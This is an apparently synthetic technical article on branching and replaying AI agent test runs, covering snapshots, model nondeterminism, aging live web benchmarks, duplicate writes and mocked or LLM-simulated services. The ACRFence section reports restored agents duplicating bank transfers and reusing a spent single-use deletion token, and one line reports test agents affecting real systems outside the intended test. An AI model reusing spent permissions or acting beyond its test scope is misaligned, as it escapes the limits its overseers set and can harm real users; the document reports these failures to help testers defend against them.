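# Replaying and branching agent tests that depend on live websites, clocks and simulated users

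## What it takes to branch an agent's run

To branch an AI agent's run, a tester returns to a point partway through it and lets the agent continue from there, often with a different action. An AI agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and carries out the actions specified in its output, such as running a command, opening a web page or sending a message. Testers can now save the state of the agent's own machine mid-run and restore it in a fraction of a second. But much of what the agent deals with is outside that machine and isn't saved, such as the data on a shop's servers, the time of day and the memory of the person it is chatting with. Testers therefore replace the outside world with substitutes, from canned answers to whole copies of websites and language models that play the customer. These substitutes differ considerably in how well they let a tester repeat and branch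 a run, and in how closely they resemble what they replace.

### The agent loop and the reasons for branching

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents behave differently from run to run, describes the agent as a loop. The program assembles a context (instructions, the conversation so far, a list of tools, earlier results) and sends it to the model. The model returns text, which the program parses into an action, usually a call to a tool such as a browser or a command line. The environment, meaning everything the tools act on, responds with an observation, such as the text of a page, an error message or a customer's reply. The program adds the observation to the context and the loop repeats. One pass through the loop is a step, and the full sequence of actions and observations is the run's trajectory.

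For example, an agent might handle a return for a customer who bought a coffee grinder from an online shop. The agent works on a virtual machine with a browser and a folder for notes. It finds the order and fills in the return form on the shop's website, gets the cost of collection from a courier's price service, and asks the customer questions in a chat. The shop's thirty-day return period ends at midnight. By step 12, at 23:40, the agent has logged in, found the order, received a quote of €6.90 and learned that the box is open but complete. At step 13 it submits the form with the reason "changed my mind", and the shop deducts a fee for opened goods. But at step 5 the customer had said that the grinder was very loud, which might have counted as a defect.

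A tester who reads this trajectory will want to know what choosing "defective" would have led to. Comparing two branches from step 12 is a better way to find out than comparing two complete runs, because the branches differ only in that action, while complete runs may differ in a dozen other ways before they reach the form.

Rare failures are another reason to branch a run. In a toy calculation by Hydari and Iqbal, a refund agent at a certain point looks up the order with probability 0.64, escalates the case with probability 0.20 and denies the request outright with probability 0.019. Seeing one denial takes about fifty tries on average. Branching from that point requires fifty short continuations instead of fifty complete runs, some of which would never reach that point.

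Branches also help find the step at which a run went wrong. The tester starts several continuations from step 3, several from step 6, and so on, and looks for where the share of successes drops. But if continuations from step 9 all fail, the run may already have gone wrong by then, or the model may be making the same mistake again at step 10.

*SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) resumes failed programming attempts from an intermediate step, because a fresh attempt can take hours and repeats the exploration and set-up of the old one. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna solved 42.5% of the tasks in a single attempt and 68.1% in at least one of four independent attempts. With branching it solved 85.8% and used less than half as many tokens as the four attempts. The model also read the results of the failed tests and wrote a corrective first action for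 each branch. Without that action, the figure fell to 49.6%, so the model mostly failed again when it restarted from a good position without a hint. *SPROUT* also treats its branch points as hypotheses about where a recovery is possible, which need not be at the first wrong step.

### Reset, replay and branch

Testers make three different demands on an environment, and each is harder to meet than the one before.

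A reset returns the environment to its initial state. This is routine for the agent's own machine, which the tester discards and replaces with a new one started from the original image. At the shop, somebody must also withdraw the return that the agent filed or supply a new order to send back.

A replay repeats the actions of the first run and returns the same observations. A log of that run is enough for this, because it already contains the response to every action. A developer who has rewritten the code that extracts order numbers from the shop's pages can test the new version against the log without contacting the shop.

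Branching a run requires responses that no log contains. The log of the product return includes the page that followed "changed my mind" but not one that followed "defective", because nobody chose that option. The branch needs a newly generated page that is consistent with the twelve earlier steps, including the order, the opened box and the quote.

A tester without snapshots can still get to step 12 by resetting the environment and repeating the first twelve actions. This takes time and works only if all twelve observations are the same as before. With a live service, the rerun may also perform the same real-world action twice.

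### What the next observation depends on

Hydari and Iqbal write the observation as a function of the action and the state of the environment, and under "environment" they include files, databases, web pages, the clock and the people who respond. For branching it helps to divide that state according to what a snapshot can hold:

oₜ₊₁ = F(lₜ, wₜ, cₜ, uₜ, aₜ)

Here aₜ is the agent's action at step t and oₜ₊₁ is the resulting observation. The local state lₜ consists of the files and process memory of the agent's machine. The external state has three parts: wₜ is the state of the remote servers, cₜ is the time, and uₜ is the state of the other party (here, the customer), including everything that determines their next reply. If F involves chance, as when a shop shuffles its recommendations, it gives a probability distribution over observations.

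A snapshot at step t stores lₜ and nothing else on that list. If the tester restores it at some later moment s and tries another action a′, the agent observes

o′ = F(lₜ, wₛ, cₛ, uₛ, a′)

with a machine from the past and a world from the present. The external state will have moved on by itself, because other customers buy things and clocks run, and the first continuation will have changed it as well.

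The model implies two grades of repeatability. An environment has exact repeatability if the same actions from the same starting point always produce identical observations. It has statistical repeatability if the same actions from the same starting point produce observations drawn from the same probability distribution. Exact repeatability is the special case in which one sequence of observations has probability 1. A repeatable environment need not be realistic. For example, a fake shop that answers every request with "OK" has exact repeatability but doesn't behave like a real shop.

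The weaker grade is enough for many purposes. Suppose a tester runs fifty branches with "defective" and fifty with "changed my mind", and each set succeeds about half the time. The standard error of the difference in success rates is then ten percentage points, and running more branches reduces it. But more branches don't remove the bias that arises if the distribution itself shifts, for example because the shop tightens its rules between the first fifty and the second fifty.

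Branching also requires that the observations after the branch point follow the right distribution given everything in the shared prefix. An environment that draws a new customer at random for every run may be statistically repeatable over whole runs but still fail this requirement, for example if the customer in the prefix had an opened box and the customer who answers at step 13 does not.

### Taking and restoring a snapshot

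The local state consists of files and memory, and *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows how to save both quickly. DeltaBox is a sandbox, an isolated machine where an agent can't damage anything outside it. Its design relies on the observation that little changes from one step to the next. In the paper's programming workload, a step changed on average 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the files.

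To take a snapshot, DeltaBox waits until the agent has finished an action and is waiting for the model's reply. It then freezes the file-system layer the agent has been writing to and adds an empty writable layer on top, so later changes leave the frozen layer intact. It also duplicates the agent's process with the fork system call, which copies the tables that map the memory but shares the memory itself until either process writes to it. The duplicate stays suspended as a template, and DeltaBox writes a copy to disk more slowly in the background. The snapshot takes 10.83 ms, during which the agent would have been waiting for the model anyway. To restore, DeltaBox ends the current process, switches the file system back to the frozen layers with a new writable layer on top, and forks the template. The new process continues from the instruction after the snapshot.

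The saved files and the saved memory have to come from the same moment. If the tester restores only the files, the running program still holds in memory the contents of documents that are no longer on disk. If the tester restores only the memory, the program works on files that later steps have altered. In the product return, the browser could then show a half-completed form while the notes file lists the form as sent.

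Some systems avoid the problem by saving only files, not process memory. Liu and colleagues forbid background processes, so every command finishes within its step and everything that lasts is on disk. A restore then boots a new virtual machine from the saved disk. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, observe that the common coding agents mostly save files rather than process memory, and conclude that a files-only design covers most present uses. That seems right for programming, but an agent on a website is harder to restore this way because its browser keeps running between steps, and a partly filled form may exist only in the browser's memory.

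Dong and colleagues compared DeltaBox's restore speed with that of E2B and CubeSandbox, two agent sandboxes that restore a whole virtual machine. They ran a tree search on tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs to fix. The search tried several fixes and returned to earlier states about 28 times per run. The mean restore took 1.86 ms on DeltaBox, 424.7 ms on E2B and 643.9 ms on CubeSandbox. Copying the files back and repeating all earlier actions took about 14.2 seconds.

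These are the developers' own measurements, and the systems save slightly different things. DeltaBox runs many branches inside one virtual machine and does not save the operating system's kernel or files outside the task's directory, which the branches share. The difference in speed matters most for automated search and for training, where saving and restoring took 41.5% of the running time on E2B and 46.3% on CubeSandbox. A tester who branches a few dozen times by hand can tolerate a half-second delay.

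This speed does not help with external state. Dong and colleagues state that DeltaBox rolls back only what is inside the sandbox and does not undo remote changes. The agent can resend requests that change nothing, such as a package download. Undoing a write to a remote database requires outside help, such as a service that supports transactions or a second action that compensates for the first. Wang and Zheng report the same limit for their branching file system and suggest a gate that holds back outgoing actions until one branch is chosen, then discards those from the other branches. In a test, however, an agent whose return form is held at the gate gets no confirmation page from the shop and has nothing real to react to.

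Branching a run also requires saving the agent's context, the record of messages that the program sends to the model. Liu and colleagues store it with every snapshot and allow branches only between steps, because in the middle of a step the machine has already changed but the model has not yet received the results. The context is text, so it is easy to copy, but it is harder to edit with some commercial models. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that the model's reasoning comes back in blocks, which the client returns with the next request. The company ties this reasoning to the conversation that produced it and checks whether the instructions, the tools or any earlier message have changed since. A branch that only adds to an unchanged prefix passes the check, but one that rewrites an earlier observation, for example to find out what the agent would have done if the courier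 had quoted €20, can fail it. Handing the prefix to a different model mostly loses the reasoning, because Anthropic drops blocks that the new model cannot read.

### Variation from the model itself

An agent's model may answer differently on a rerun even if everything around it is identical. Some of this variation is deliberate, because the model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) and the software draws one at random. A fixed seed for the random numbers reproduces the draw, and a temperature setting of zero removes it by making the software always take the most probable token. Outputs can still vary because servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) in the last digits. That is enough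 to change the choice between two almost equally probable tokens, and every later token may then change too. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports tests of fifty trials each on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with up to 18 different outputs in a single test. Routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size reduced this to one output in every test, with an average slowdown of about a third. Testers who run an open model themselves can get the same consistency by using vLLM's *Batch Invariance* mode, still in beta, with a fixed seed. They also need to keep to one type of chip, since *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) notes that the same model, prompt and software can give different outputs on different types. Customers of a commercial service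 have far less control. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, ignores the temperature setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*.

This variation in the model's choices is a smaller obstacle to branching than it looks. A branch inherits its prefix from the snapshot and the saved context, so the model doesn't have to reproduce the first twelve steps. After the branch point, a tester looking for rare failures wants the model to vary. Both grades of repeatability therefore hold the actions fixed and describe only the environment.

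### The product return at step 12

Suppose the tester takes a snapshot at 23:40, after step 12, and restores it at 09:00 the next morning so that the agent can choose "defective". The snapshot restores the browser and its half-completed form, the login cookie, the notes containing the €6.90 quote and, with the saved context, the whole conversation.

The shop's server, however, already holds the return that the first continuation filed for this order, and it may have ended the cookie's login session. The form looks open in the restored browser, but submitting it produces an error. The courier's service may now charge €7.40, so the price in the agent's notes may be out of date. The machine's clock shows nine in the morning, nine hours after the return window closed, so the return would now fail whether the agent chose "defective" or "changed my mind". The customer has also read about the fee.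 If the agent asks about the noise again, they may well describe it as a fault from the start, which they did not do the evening before.

Restoring the snapshot within the minute would keep the clock, and probably the courier's price, consistent with the snapshot, but it would not isolate the branches from each other. Two branches that start at 23:41 have separate browsers but share one order at the shop and one customer, who receives two sets of questions about the same grinder.

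## Live web services

The simplest way to deal with external state is to restore only the agent's machine and let the agent continue with the real shop and courier. Most tests on live websites use complete runs rather than branches, but they show how much a site changes between runs, and the same changes affect branches.

### What differs between two visits

The content of a live website changes constantly. A shop may sell its last grinder between two branches, and so offer the customer an exchange in only one of them. Layout changes less often but can disrupt a test more. If the shop moves the field for the return reason to a second page, an agent that reads the page will probably find it, but a script that repeats recorded clicks will not.

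Pages also depend on where and when somebody opens them. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) audited WebVoyager, a widely used benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 live sites. They note that the sports site ESPN may show or hide ice hockey on its home page depending on the visitor's location, that Amazon adapts its language to the location, and that visitors in the European Union may have to dismiss a cookie banner first. One task asks for locksmiths that are "open now", so its answer depends on the time of day. Many published studies that use WebVoyager don't report where their agents ran.

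Two visitors in the same place at the same time can still get different pages. Shops personalise their recommendations, and many sites run A/B tests, which show different versions of a page to different visitors and compare the results. A site usually stores the visitor's version in a cookie, so a branch restored from a snapshot tends to keep the version its prefix used, while a fresh run may get a different one.

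Many sites put a one-time session token in each form, which can cause a restored snapshot to fail. If the first continuation has already submitted the return form, the restored browser still has the old token, and the server rejects it. Open network connections cause a similar problem because the remote machine holds half of each connection's state. Dong and colleagues keep their agent's long-lived connections to the language model in a separate process outside the snapshot, since a duplicated process can't safely share them.

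Branching also looks suspicious to websites because it produces many nearly identical requests in a short time. Sites respond with rate limits, which cap the number of requests from one address, or with CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell people from programs. Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) found in *Back to Basics* that bot checks became more frequent as they sent more requests from one address. For one of their benchmarks, they therefore allowed only one run per site at a time, with a two-minute pause between runs. At that pace, fifty five-minute branches would take almost six hours, during which prices and stock can change. *Surfer 2* (2025) instead rotated requests through several addresses and sent all tasks that depended on Google to Bing. This avoids some blocks, but rotating addresses may change the visitor's apparent location, and Bing returns different results from Google.

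Timeouts are harder to attribute. An agent may see an error page because the shop's server was briefly slow, but the delay can also be on the tester's side. Pham-Dinh and colleagues ran at most 24 browsers per server because, with more, calls to the model timed out and runs ended early.

A tester can keep some of this variation from biasing a comparison by alternating "defective" and "changed my mind" branches, so that slow changes at the shop affect both about equally. This helps with changes to prices and page designs, but not if the first branch has already used up the order.

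### How live benchmarks age

WebVoyager appeared in 2024, and more than 75 of its tasks contain fixed dates, such as a hotel stay in Bali from 1 to 4 January 2024. Once the dates had passed, the tasks became impossible as written. *Agent-E* (2024) moved the dates forward by eight months. Pham-Dinh and colleagues moved the dates of 64 hotel and flight tasks forward by three years. The new date affects a task's difficulty, because an agent may have to click through a calendar month by month to reach a distant date. Akkil and colleagues replaced the fixed dates with relative ones, so the Bali stay always begins twenty days after the test. This keeps the calendar work constant, but prices and room availability still change.

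According to Akkil and colleagues, WebVoyager's creators haven't actively maintained it, and each evaluator has repaired it differently. The developers of the agent Browser Use dropped 55 tasks as impossible, many of which Akkil and colleagues consider merely difficult. Skyvern's developers dropped 8 tasks and made others easier, for example by asking for a cookie recipe with at least 4.5 stars instead of five. OpenAI removed an unknown number of tasks when it tested its agent Operator.

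The choice of tasks measurably affects an agent's success rate. Pham-Dinh and colleagues reduced WebVoyager's 643 tasks to 536 by removing 48 that earlier teams had treated as impossible, 16 with outdated wording, and all 43 on the Cambridge Dictionary site, where 93% of runs ended with the agent reporting a bot check. One of their agents succeeded on 60.3% of the full set and 69.2% of the reduced set, although tasks were not removed based on whether it had solved them. The best agents on WebVoyager are often only a few percentage points apart, so a nine-point difference from the task list alone is enough to change their ranking.

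Operator's scores differ even more. OpenAI reported 87%, while Akkil and colleagues measured 68.6% on their revised benchmark. But they also replaced easy tasks, required the agent to stay on the named site and had people score every run, so changes to the websites explain at most part of the gap.

Online-Mind2Web has had more upkeep. It started from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of tasks with solutions recorded on saved copies of websites. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) checked 650 of these tasks for *An Illusion of Progress?* and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated solutions. They built a new set of 300 live tasks on 136 sites, excluding sites with strong bot protection, and promised that if a task stopped working, they would replace it with one of similar difficulty.

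The update log on the *Online-Mind2Web* dataset page lists six changed tasks in April 2025 and 36 in November, including three of the April replacements. The maintainers made these changes after users reported tasks that were no longer valid or encountered CAPTCHAs. By 2 January 2026, they had changed 49 of the 300 tasks at least once, about one in six within nine months. They try to keep each replacement on the same site and at a similar number of steps, so old and new scores are roughly comparable, but they are not results on the same test.

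In 2026, Pham-Dinh and colleagues set aside another nine sites, with 20 tasks in total, because at least half of their runs there had ended at a bot check, including all eight on Google Shopping. The evidence for each site is limited, since most had only one or two tasks and a tester on another network might have got through. Excluding the 20 tasks raised the score only slightly, from 25.7% to 26.1%.

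Both benchmarks remain in use. OSU NLP, the Ohio State University group behind Online-Mind2Web, accepts results for its leaderboard and has outsourced the human scoring, so it can finish a review within a few days. Princeton University runs a second leaderboard, *Online Mind2Web*, but has paused adding new models. *WebHarbor* (2026) reuses suitable WebVoyager tasks word for word on local mirrors of the sites, where the pages no longer change by themselves.

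Newer live benchmarks have the same problem. *WebFovea* (2026) reports a test on 100 live tasks in which 13 reference answers no longer matched the site or used a different definition of the quantity, and 16 sites were unreachable from the testers' network. The developers suggest storing every reference answer with a dated screenshot. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) describes KNOWS, a benchmark whose makers chose tasks that depend as little as possible on the date or on any single site. They have committed to regularly checking 23 web addresses and 20 tasks by hand, and to archiving each old version. The archive preserves the tasks and scoring code but not the websites, so nobody can repeat an old run exactly.

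A changing site also makes scoring harder because there is often no fixed correct answer, so testers use people or a language model as the judge. Xue and colleagues built a judge that agreed with people on about 85% of runs, and they found that WebVoyager's original method agreed less often. The model behind WebVoyager's original judge has since been retired, so Pham-Dinh and colleagues had to use a different one, and even a saved run might now get a different score.

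### Reads and writes

Most of these benchmark tasks only require the agent to look something up. One WebVoyager task asked the agent to "book" a hotel in Paris, but the intention was only to find one, so Akkil and colleagues changed the wording. The benchmarks' evidence about repeatability therefore mostly concerns reads, which are requests that fetch information and leave the server's data essentially unchanged. The result of a read may change over time, but the tester can always send the request again.

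A write changes something on the server or in the world, for example by filing a return, making a payment or sending a message. The tester can't undo it by restoring a snapshot. The agent can't always tell which actions are writes. Opening a product page may change the shop's later recommendations, and putting an item in the basket may reserve it so that other customers can't buy it.

Distributed-systems researchers call this the output commit problem. Suppose a program saves its state, sends a message to the outside world and then crashes. Rolling the program back to the saved state erases its record of the message, but the recipient still has the message. The classic solution is to delay each outgoing message until the program has stored enough information to recover the state from which it sends that message. After a crash, the program can then recover without rolling back past any message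 it has sent.

This solution suits crash recovery, where the aim is to continue the same execution. A tester who branches from step 12 wants to go back to the state before the agent submitted the form at step 13 and do something else. Storing more information about the first continuation doesn't delete the return it left in the shop's database.

### Ten duplicate transfers

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, tested what happens when an agent repeats a write after a restore. They ran Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with the open model Qwen3-32B and connected it to a simulated bank. The agent attached a long random identifier to each transfer, which the bank used to recognise duplicates. The researchers saved the agent's state after it checked the payment but before it sent the money. They then let the transfer go through, restored the saved state and let the agent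 continue.

In all ten trials, the bank made the transfer twice. After the restore, the model wrote a new identifier, so the bank treated the repeated request as a new transfer. Ten trials without a restore produced no duplicates, which rules out a general tendency of the agent to pay twice. The test used one model and a bank built for the purpose, so the rate need not hold elsewhere. The mechanism is general, however, because a language model composes the request again after a restart and may change any part of it, while a conventional program can be written to resend exactly the same request.

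They also tried the reverse case, in which the agent repeats an action it should not be able to repeat. A manager approved the deletion of one customer's data with a single-use token, and the agent carried out the deletion. Restoring the agent to the moment before the deletion gave it back the token and erased its memory of having used it. When the server checked only that the token was genuine, the agent could use it for a second deletion in both attempts. When the server kept its own list of used tokens, it rejected every reuse. Branching from a snapshot can therefore make a spent permission look valid to the agent, and whether the agent can use it again depends entirely on the remote service's records.

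Zheng and colleagues surveyed twelve agent frameworks and found reports of repeated or stale side effects, including duplicate emails and charges, in all of them. None guarantees that an outside action happens exactly once. In one of them, Google's Agent Development Kit, rewinding a session doesn't undo its external effects, according to the documentation.

Zheng and colleagues propose a defence, also called ACRFence, that sits between the agent and its tools and logs every irreversible call with its arguments and response. After a restore, a second language model compares each new call with the log. It is supposed to ignore details that normally vary, such as identifiers and times, and compare those that show the call's intention, such as the amount and recipient. If the new call means the same as the old one, ACRFence returns the recorded response and sends nothing to the service. If the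 meaning differs, ACRFence blocks the call, shows the earlier entry and requires an explicit fork, which gives the continuation a new branch identifier. If the agent is about to reuse a spent credential, ACRFence warns it before the call.

The paper implements the failures that this defence is meant to prevent, but not the defence itself. The comparing model could also make mistakes. If it treats two different payments as the same, the agent receives confirmation of a transfer that never took place.

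Under this rule, if a branch of the product return test chose "changed my mind" again, the agent would get the old confirmation page and the shop would not receive a second form. A branch that chose "defective" would need a fork. The fork would make clear that the tester wants a new action, but the shop's server would still hold the first return.

### Remedies and their limits

An idempotency key is an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated write. The service carries out the first request with a given key and answers later requests with the stored result. The random identifier in the bank experiment was meant to do this, but it failed because the model generated a new one. The tester can prevent this by using ordinary software to generate the key, for example from the run and step numbers, so a restored agent sends the same key again. But the key only prevents duplicates. If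 the branch sends "defective" with the old key, the service will typically reject the changed request or return the old result. If it uses a new key, the service will process a second return. Many websites meant for people don't accept such keys.

A compensating action reverses the effect of an earlier one. For example, the tester could cancel the first return before starting the next branch. The order may then be open again, but its history contains a return and a cancellation, the customer has received two emails, and the shop may be more suspicious of the next request. A refund can take days, and some actions, such as sending a message, can't be reversed. Compensation produces a new server state that resembles wₜ (in the notation of the first section) in some respects, and the tester has to know which of these matter to the agent.

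Vendors' test accounts avoid some of the damage. Many payment companies, for example, offer a test mode in which developers use fake card numbers and no money moves. The agent can change data there and get real replies from the company's software. But a test account usually covers only one company's service, so the payment may be fake while the shop's order is real. The account's data may be sparse, and its fraud checks may differ from the real ones. Changes also persist in the account, so unless the vendor offers a reset, the second branch starts with whatever the first one left behind. A tester who needs ten branches could prepare ten identical orders in ten accounts, but the restored browser and the agent's context would still refer to the order in the prefix.

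The last option is the gate that Wang and Zheng suggest, which holds back outgoing writes until the tester has chosen a branch. They designed their branching system for programming agents that try several fixes at once. The first branch to succeed commits its changes, and the system invalidates the others. Holding back writes works well for these agents because they can usually test a fix on their own machine without needing an outside reply. It also works for a message at the end of a run, such as a closing email to the customer.

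The agent often can't continue mid-run without the site's reply, as with the return form. If the tester supplies a made-up reply, that part of the test is no longer live. The delay is also much longer than in ordinary crash recovery, where a program only waits for its records to reach the disk. Choosing between branches can take minutes or hours, and by then the shop may have ended the session.

All of these measures require the tester to know which outside systems the agent can reach. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported that agents under test had affected real systems outside the intended test.

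### What only a live test can show

A live site responds to every action, including those that no tester anticipated. An agent that leaves the expected path can open an obscure help page, use another filter or search a different site. This freedom makes it harder to measure how well an agent navigates a particular website. Xue and colleagues built a simple agent that ran a Google search and clicked on a result, and it solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks without further work on the website. It solved 22% of the tasks on their own benchmark. They therefore instruct agents not to use Google Search, which makes the test a better measure of website navigation but less representative of how people use the web.

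Live sites also contain difficulties that builders of imitations tend to leave out. Akkil and colleagues mention elaborate date pickers, pop-ups, endless scrolling and pages embedded within other pages. In their test, Operator's success rate ranged from 35% on Booking.com to 100% on Apple's site. The tasks differed between sites, so the range doesn't isolate the effect of site design, but it is a reason for caution about results from a handful of websites.

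Only a live run can show whether the shop lets an agent in at all, whether its current form still works, and whether the courier accepts the booking, because the builder of a substitute has to decide these answers in advance. Testers also need a live run to check whether a substitute is accurate. For the product return, this means submitting "defective" on a real order at least once and comparing the shop's response with the substitute's.

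## Mocked services

A mock answers the agent's requests in place of a real service, so the tester can reset it, copy it or make it fail without affecting anyone else. It usually imitates an API (application programming interface), the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs. Suppose the shop and the courier in the product return both offer APIs, and the agent calls these instead of filling in web forms. The tester can then use a stub, which returns fixed answers, a stateful fake, which is a small working program with its own database, or a language model, which makes up each reply from the service's documentation and the earlier calls.

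### Stubs

A stub is little more than a table of requests and replies. If the agent asks the courier for a price, the stub looks up the request and returns €6.90, regardless of the branch or the date. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) uses ten simulated tools, including a calendar, email and a weather service, that always return the same output for the same input. Any difference between two runs must therefore come from the agent's model, and the study measures these differences.

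A stub with fixed replies can give a wrong answer when the agent reads data it has just changed. For example, the agent files the return as "defective", and the stub confirms it. The agent then looks up the order to check, but the stub returns its only order record, which shows a delivered grinder and no return. A careful agent may conclude that the filing failed and file again. The tester could script a second lookup reply that includes the return, but an agent that looks up the order twice before filing would then see a return that doesn't exist yet.

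Branches make this worse, because the tester has to write replies for both "changed my mind", which should lead to a fee, and "defective", which shouldn't. A stub gives the same replies every time, but it only suits services that the agent reads from without changing, such as the courier's price list.

### Stateful fakes

In a stateful fake, filing the return adds a row to a table of returns, and looking up the order runs a query that finds this row. The agent sees a return with the reason "defective" in one branch, and the other reason and the fee in the second. The tester doesn't write either reply, only the rule that connects reasons to fees.

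AppWorld (Trivedi et al., 2024) is a large example. It contains simplified versions of nine everyday apps, including Amazon, Gmail, Spotify and the payment app Venmo. According to *ProST* (2025), which uses AppWorld in its experiments, the apps have 457 API functions and 101 database tables. The tables hold 370,000 rows about roughly 100 invented people, and 1,780 automatic tests cover 98% of the code. The agent acts by writing Python programs that call the apps, and a typical task needs about ten calls.

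Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, used AppWorld for branching. They let an agent work on each of 65 tasks until its first successful change to an app's data, then saved the conversation and the database from just before and just after that change. They started 1,040 continuations from these checkpoints, using two models. To check the copies, they reran every continuation's code from its restored starting point. The final database was identical to the first run's in 1,037 cases and differed only in a randomly drawn delivery time in the other three.

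Those three cases show what a tester has to save besides the database. A fake computes its reply and its new state from four inputs:

(oₜ₊₁, wₜ₊₁) = f(wₜ, cₜ, rₜ, aₜ)

As before, wₜ is the state of the service, now a database on the tester's own machine, cₜ is the time and aₜ is the agent's action. The new term rₜ is the state of the random-number generator. The function f is ordinary code, so the same inputs always give the same result, and a tester who saves wₜ, cₜ and rₜ can branch exactly. Saving only the generator's original seed isn't enough to branch partway through a run, because restarting from it would repeat the random numbers that the prefix has already used. Requests that the agent sends in parallel also have to reach the database in the same order.

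The fake's state must also match the state of the agent's machine. Pakhomov and colleagues restored the database and the conversation but not the Python interpreter's memory, so variables the agent had set earlier were lost. Their continuations therefore resemble a handover to a colleague more than an uninterrupted run. Testers can avoid this by taking a full snapshot of the agent's machine at the same moment as they copy the database.

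An accessible database also makes scoring easier. AppWorld's evaluator can score a stored final database, so the tester can repeat the scoring long after the run. *MobileGym* (2026), a simulated phone environment, stores its complete state as structured text and compares the state at the start and end of a run. It reports every change the task didn't call for, such as a message the agent shouldn't have sent. In the product return example, this kind of check would find a duplicate return even if the agent's final message to the customer mentioned only one.

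The main difficulty is the work of building the fake, and language models now do much of it. In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a model generate 1,000 fakes, averaging 18.5 tables, 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code each. The model wrote ten tasks for each fake and then only the operations those tasks required. This saves work when the fakes are used for training, but a branch may need an operation that none of the tasks required. In *MCP-Persona* (2026), a model instead turns recorded calls to real tools, both successful and failed, into code that checks each request and stores its effects, so the fake reproduces at least the errors in the recordings.

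### Replies written by a language model

A language model can stand in for a service without anyone programming a mock. When the agent asks for a collection price, the model reads the courier's documentation and writes a plausible reply, such as €7.10. When the agent files the return, the model writes a confirmation with a return number. If the agent then looks up the order, the model should find the return in the call history and include it. It usually does, but no code enforces this, so the order may show a different return number or a different price for the grinder.

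ToolEmu (Ruan et al., 2023) uses this method to look for dangerous behaviour, such as deleting records or transferring money, without real consequences. GPT-4 simulates 311 tools across 144 test cases. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), which still relies on ToolEmu, describes its adversarial version, in which each test case specifies what the user's instruction leaves open and which actions would be risky. The emulator then generates a situation in which the agent is likely to make a mistake. If the instruction were "send back the grinder", for example, it might generate an account with two grinders.

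According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), human reviewers accepted 68.8% of the identified failures as real-world risks, and a test took about 15 minutes instead of about eight hours in a real sandbox. Reviewers rejected the other 31.2%. The survey calls this a false positive rate, but it doesn't show how often ToolEmu flags a safe run or how many failures it misses. Because the emulator is designed to provoke failures, the results also don't show how often an agent would fail in ordinary use. The results are for the 2023 version of GPT-4, but *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) still recommends such emulation before an agent gets access to real tools.

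*StableToolBench* keeps agent tests usable when live APIs disappear. Its predecessor, ToolBench, had agents call thousands of public APIs, but only 44.4% of the calls succeeded when Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested them. *StableToolBench* puts a server between the agent and the APIs. The server first searches a cache for an earlier reply to the same function with the same arguments. If it finds none, it calls the real API, and if that fails, GPT-4 writes a reply from the documentation and up to five real examples. The server stores the reply, real or invented, for the next identical request. Disabling half of the working tools lowered the agents' scores considerably without this server but hardly changed them with it.

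The final cache had hit rates between 76% and 97%. The lowest rates came from newer models using depth-first search, in which the agent backs up and tries a different action, much as a tester does when branching. These models had hit rates of 76% and 78% with the search, and 91% and 88% without it. An earlier version of the cache, with 92% of the final entries, had a hit rate of only about 35%. The last entries therefore probably came from the same agents working on the same tasks, and an agent that does something new is likely to get far more invented replies.

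Those scores and models are now out of date. In *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) replaced GPT-4 with MirrorAPI, a small open model trained on about 95,000 requests and replies, some of them synthetic, for more than 7,000 APIs. They measured its resemblance to the real services with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlapping word sequences. MirrorAPI scored 74 to 86 on APIs from its training data and 36 on successful calls to new ones, where GPT-4o scored 13. OpenAI's o1-preview was rated higher than MirrorAPI for following the new APIs' documentation, but its replies were less like the real ones, with a BLEU score of 19, which suggests that documentation alone is a poor guide to what a service returns.

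On 158 tasks whose APIs still worked, agents did about as well with MirrorAPI as with the real services, and much worse when GPT-4o generated the replies. But MirrorAPI receives only the current request and the API's documentation, not the earlier calls. That is enough for looking up the weather, but if an agent files a return and then looks up the order, the record MirrorAPI generates can't take the return into account.

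*Firefly* (2026) relies more on real replies. Its simulator searches recorded API calls for similar ones, and a language model checks whether any of them answers the new request. If none does, the simulator returns an error instead of inventing an answer. Of the replies the agent received, 78.9% were exact copies of real outputs.

### Contradictions in invented replies

A language model that simulates a service may answer the same request differently the second time. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) reduces this inconsistency by putting all earlier calls and replies for a task into the simulator's prompt. Sixteen runs with ten calls each produce at most 160 entries, few enough to include in full.

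To branch a test, the tester has to split this record at the branch point. Every branch should inherit the €6.90 quote from the shared prefix, but the order record that followed "defective" must not appear in the branch that chose "changed my mind". Separate histories can also leave out events the simulator needs. The simulator in *Simulate to Generalize* (2026) has one history per app, so a refund from the shop would be missing from the history it uses to write the customer's bank statement.

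A cache returns the same reply to identical requests, which is wrong if the state has changed between them. StableToolBench's cache identifies a reply by the function and its arguments. Looking up an order takes the same arguments before and after the return, so the agent would get the old record, just as it would from a stub. The tester could include in the cache key a value that identifies all earlier writes, but the cache would then miss more often.

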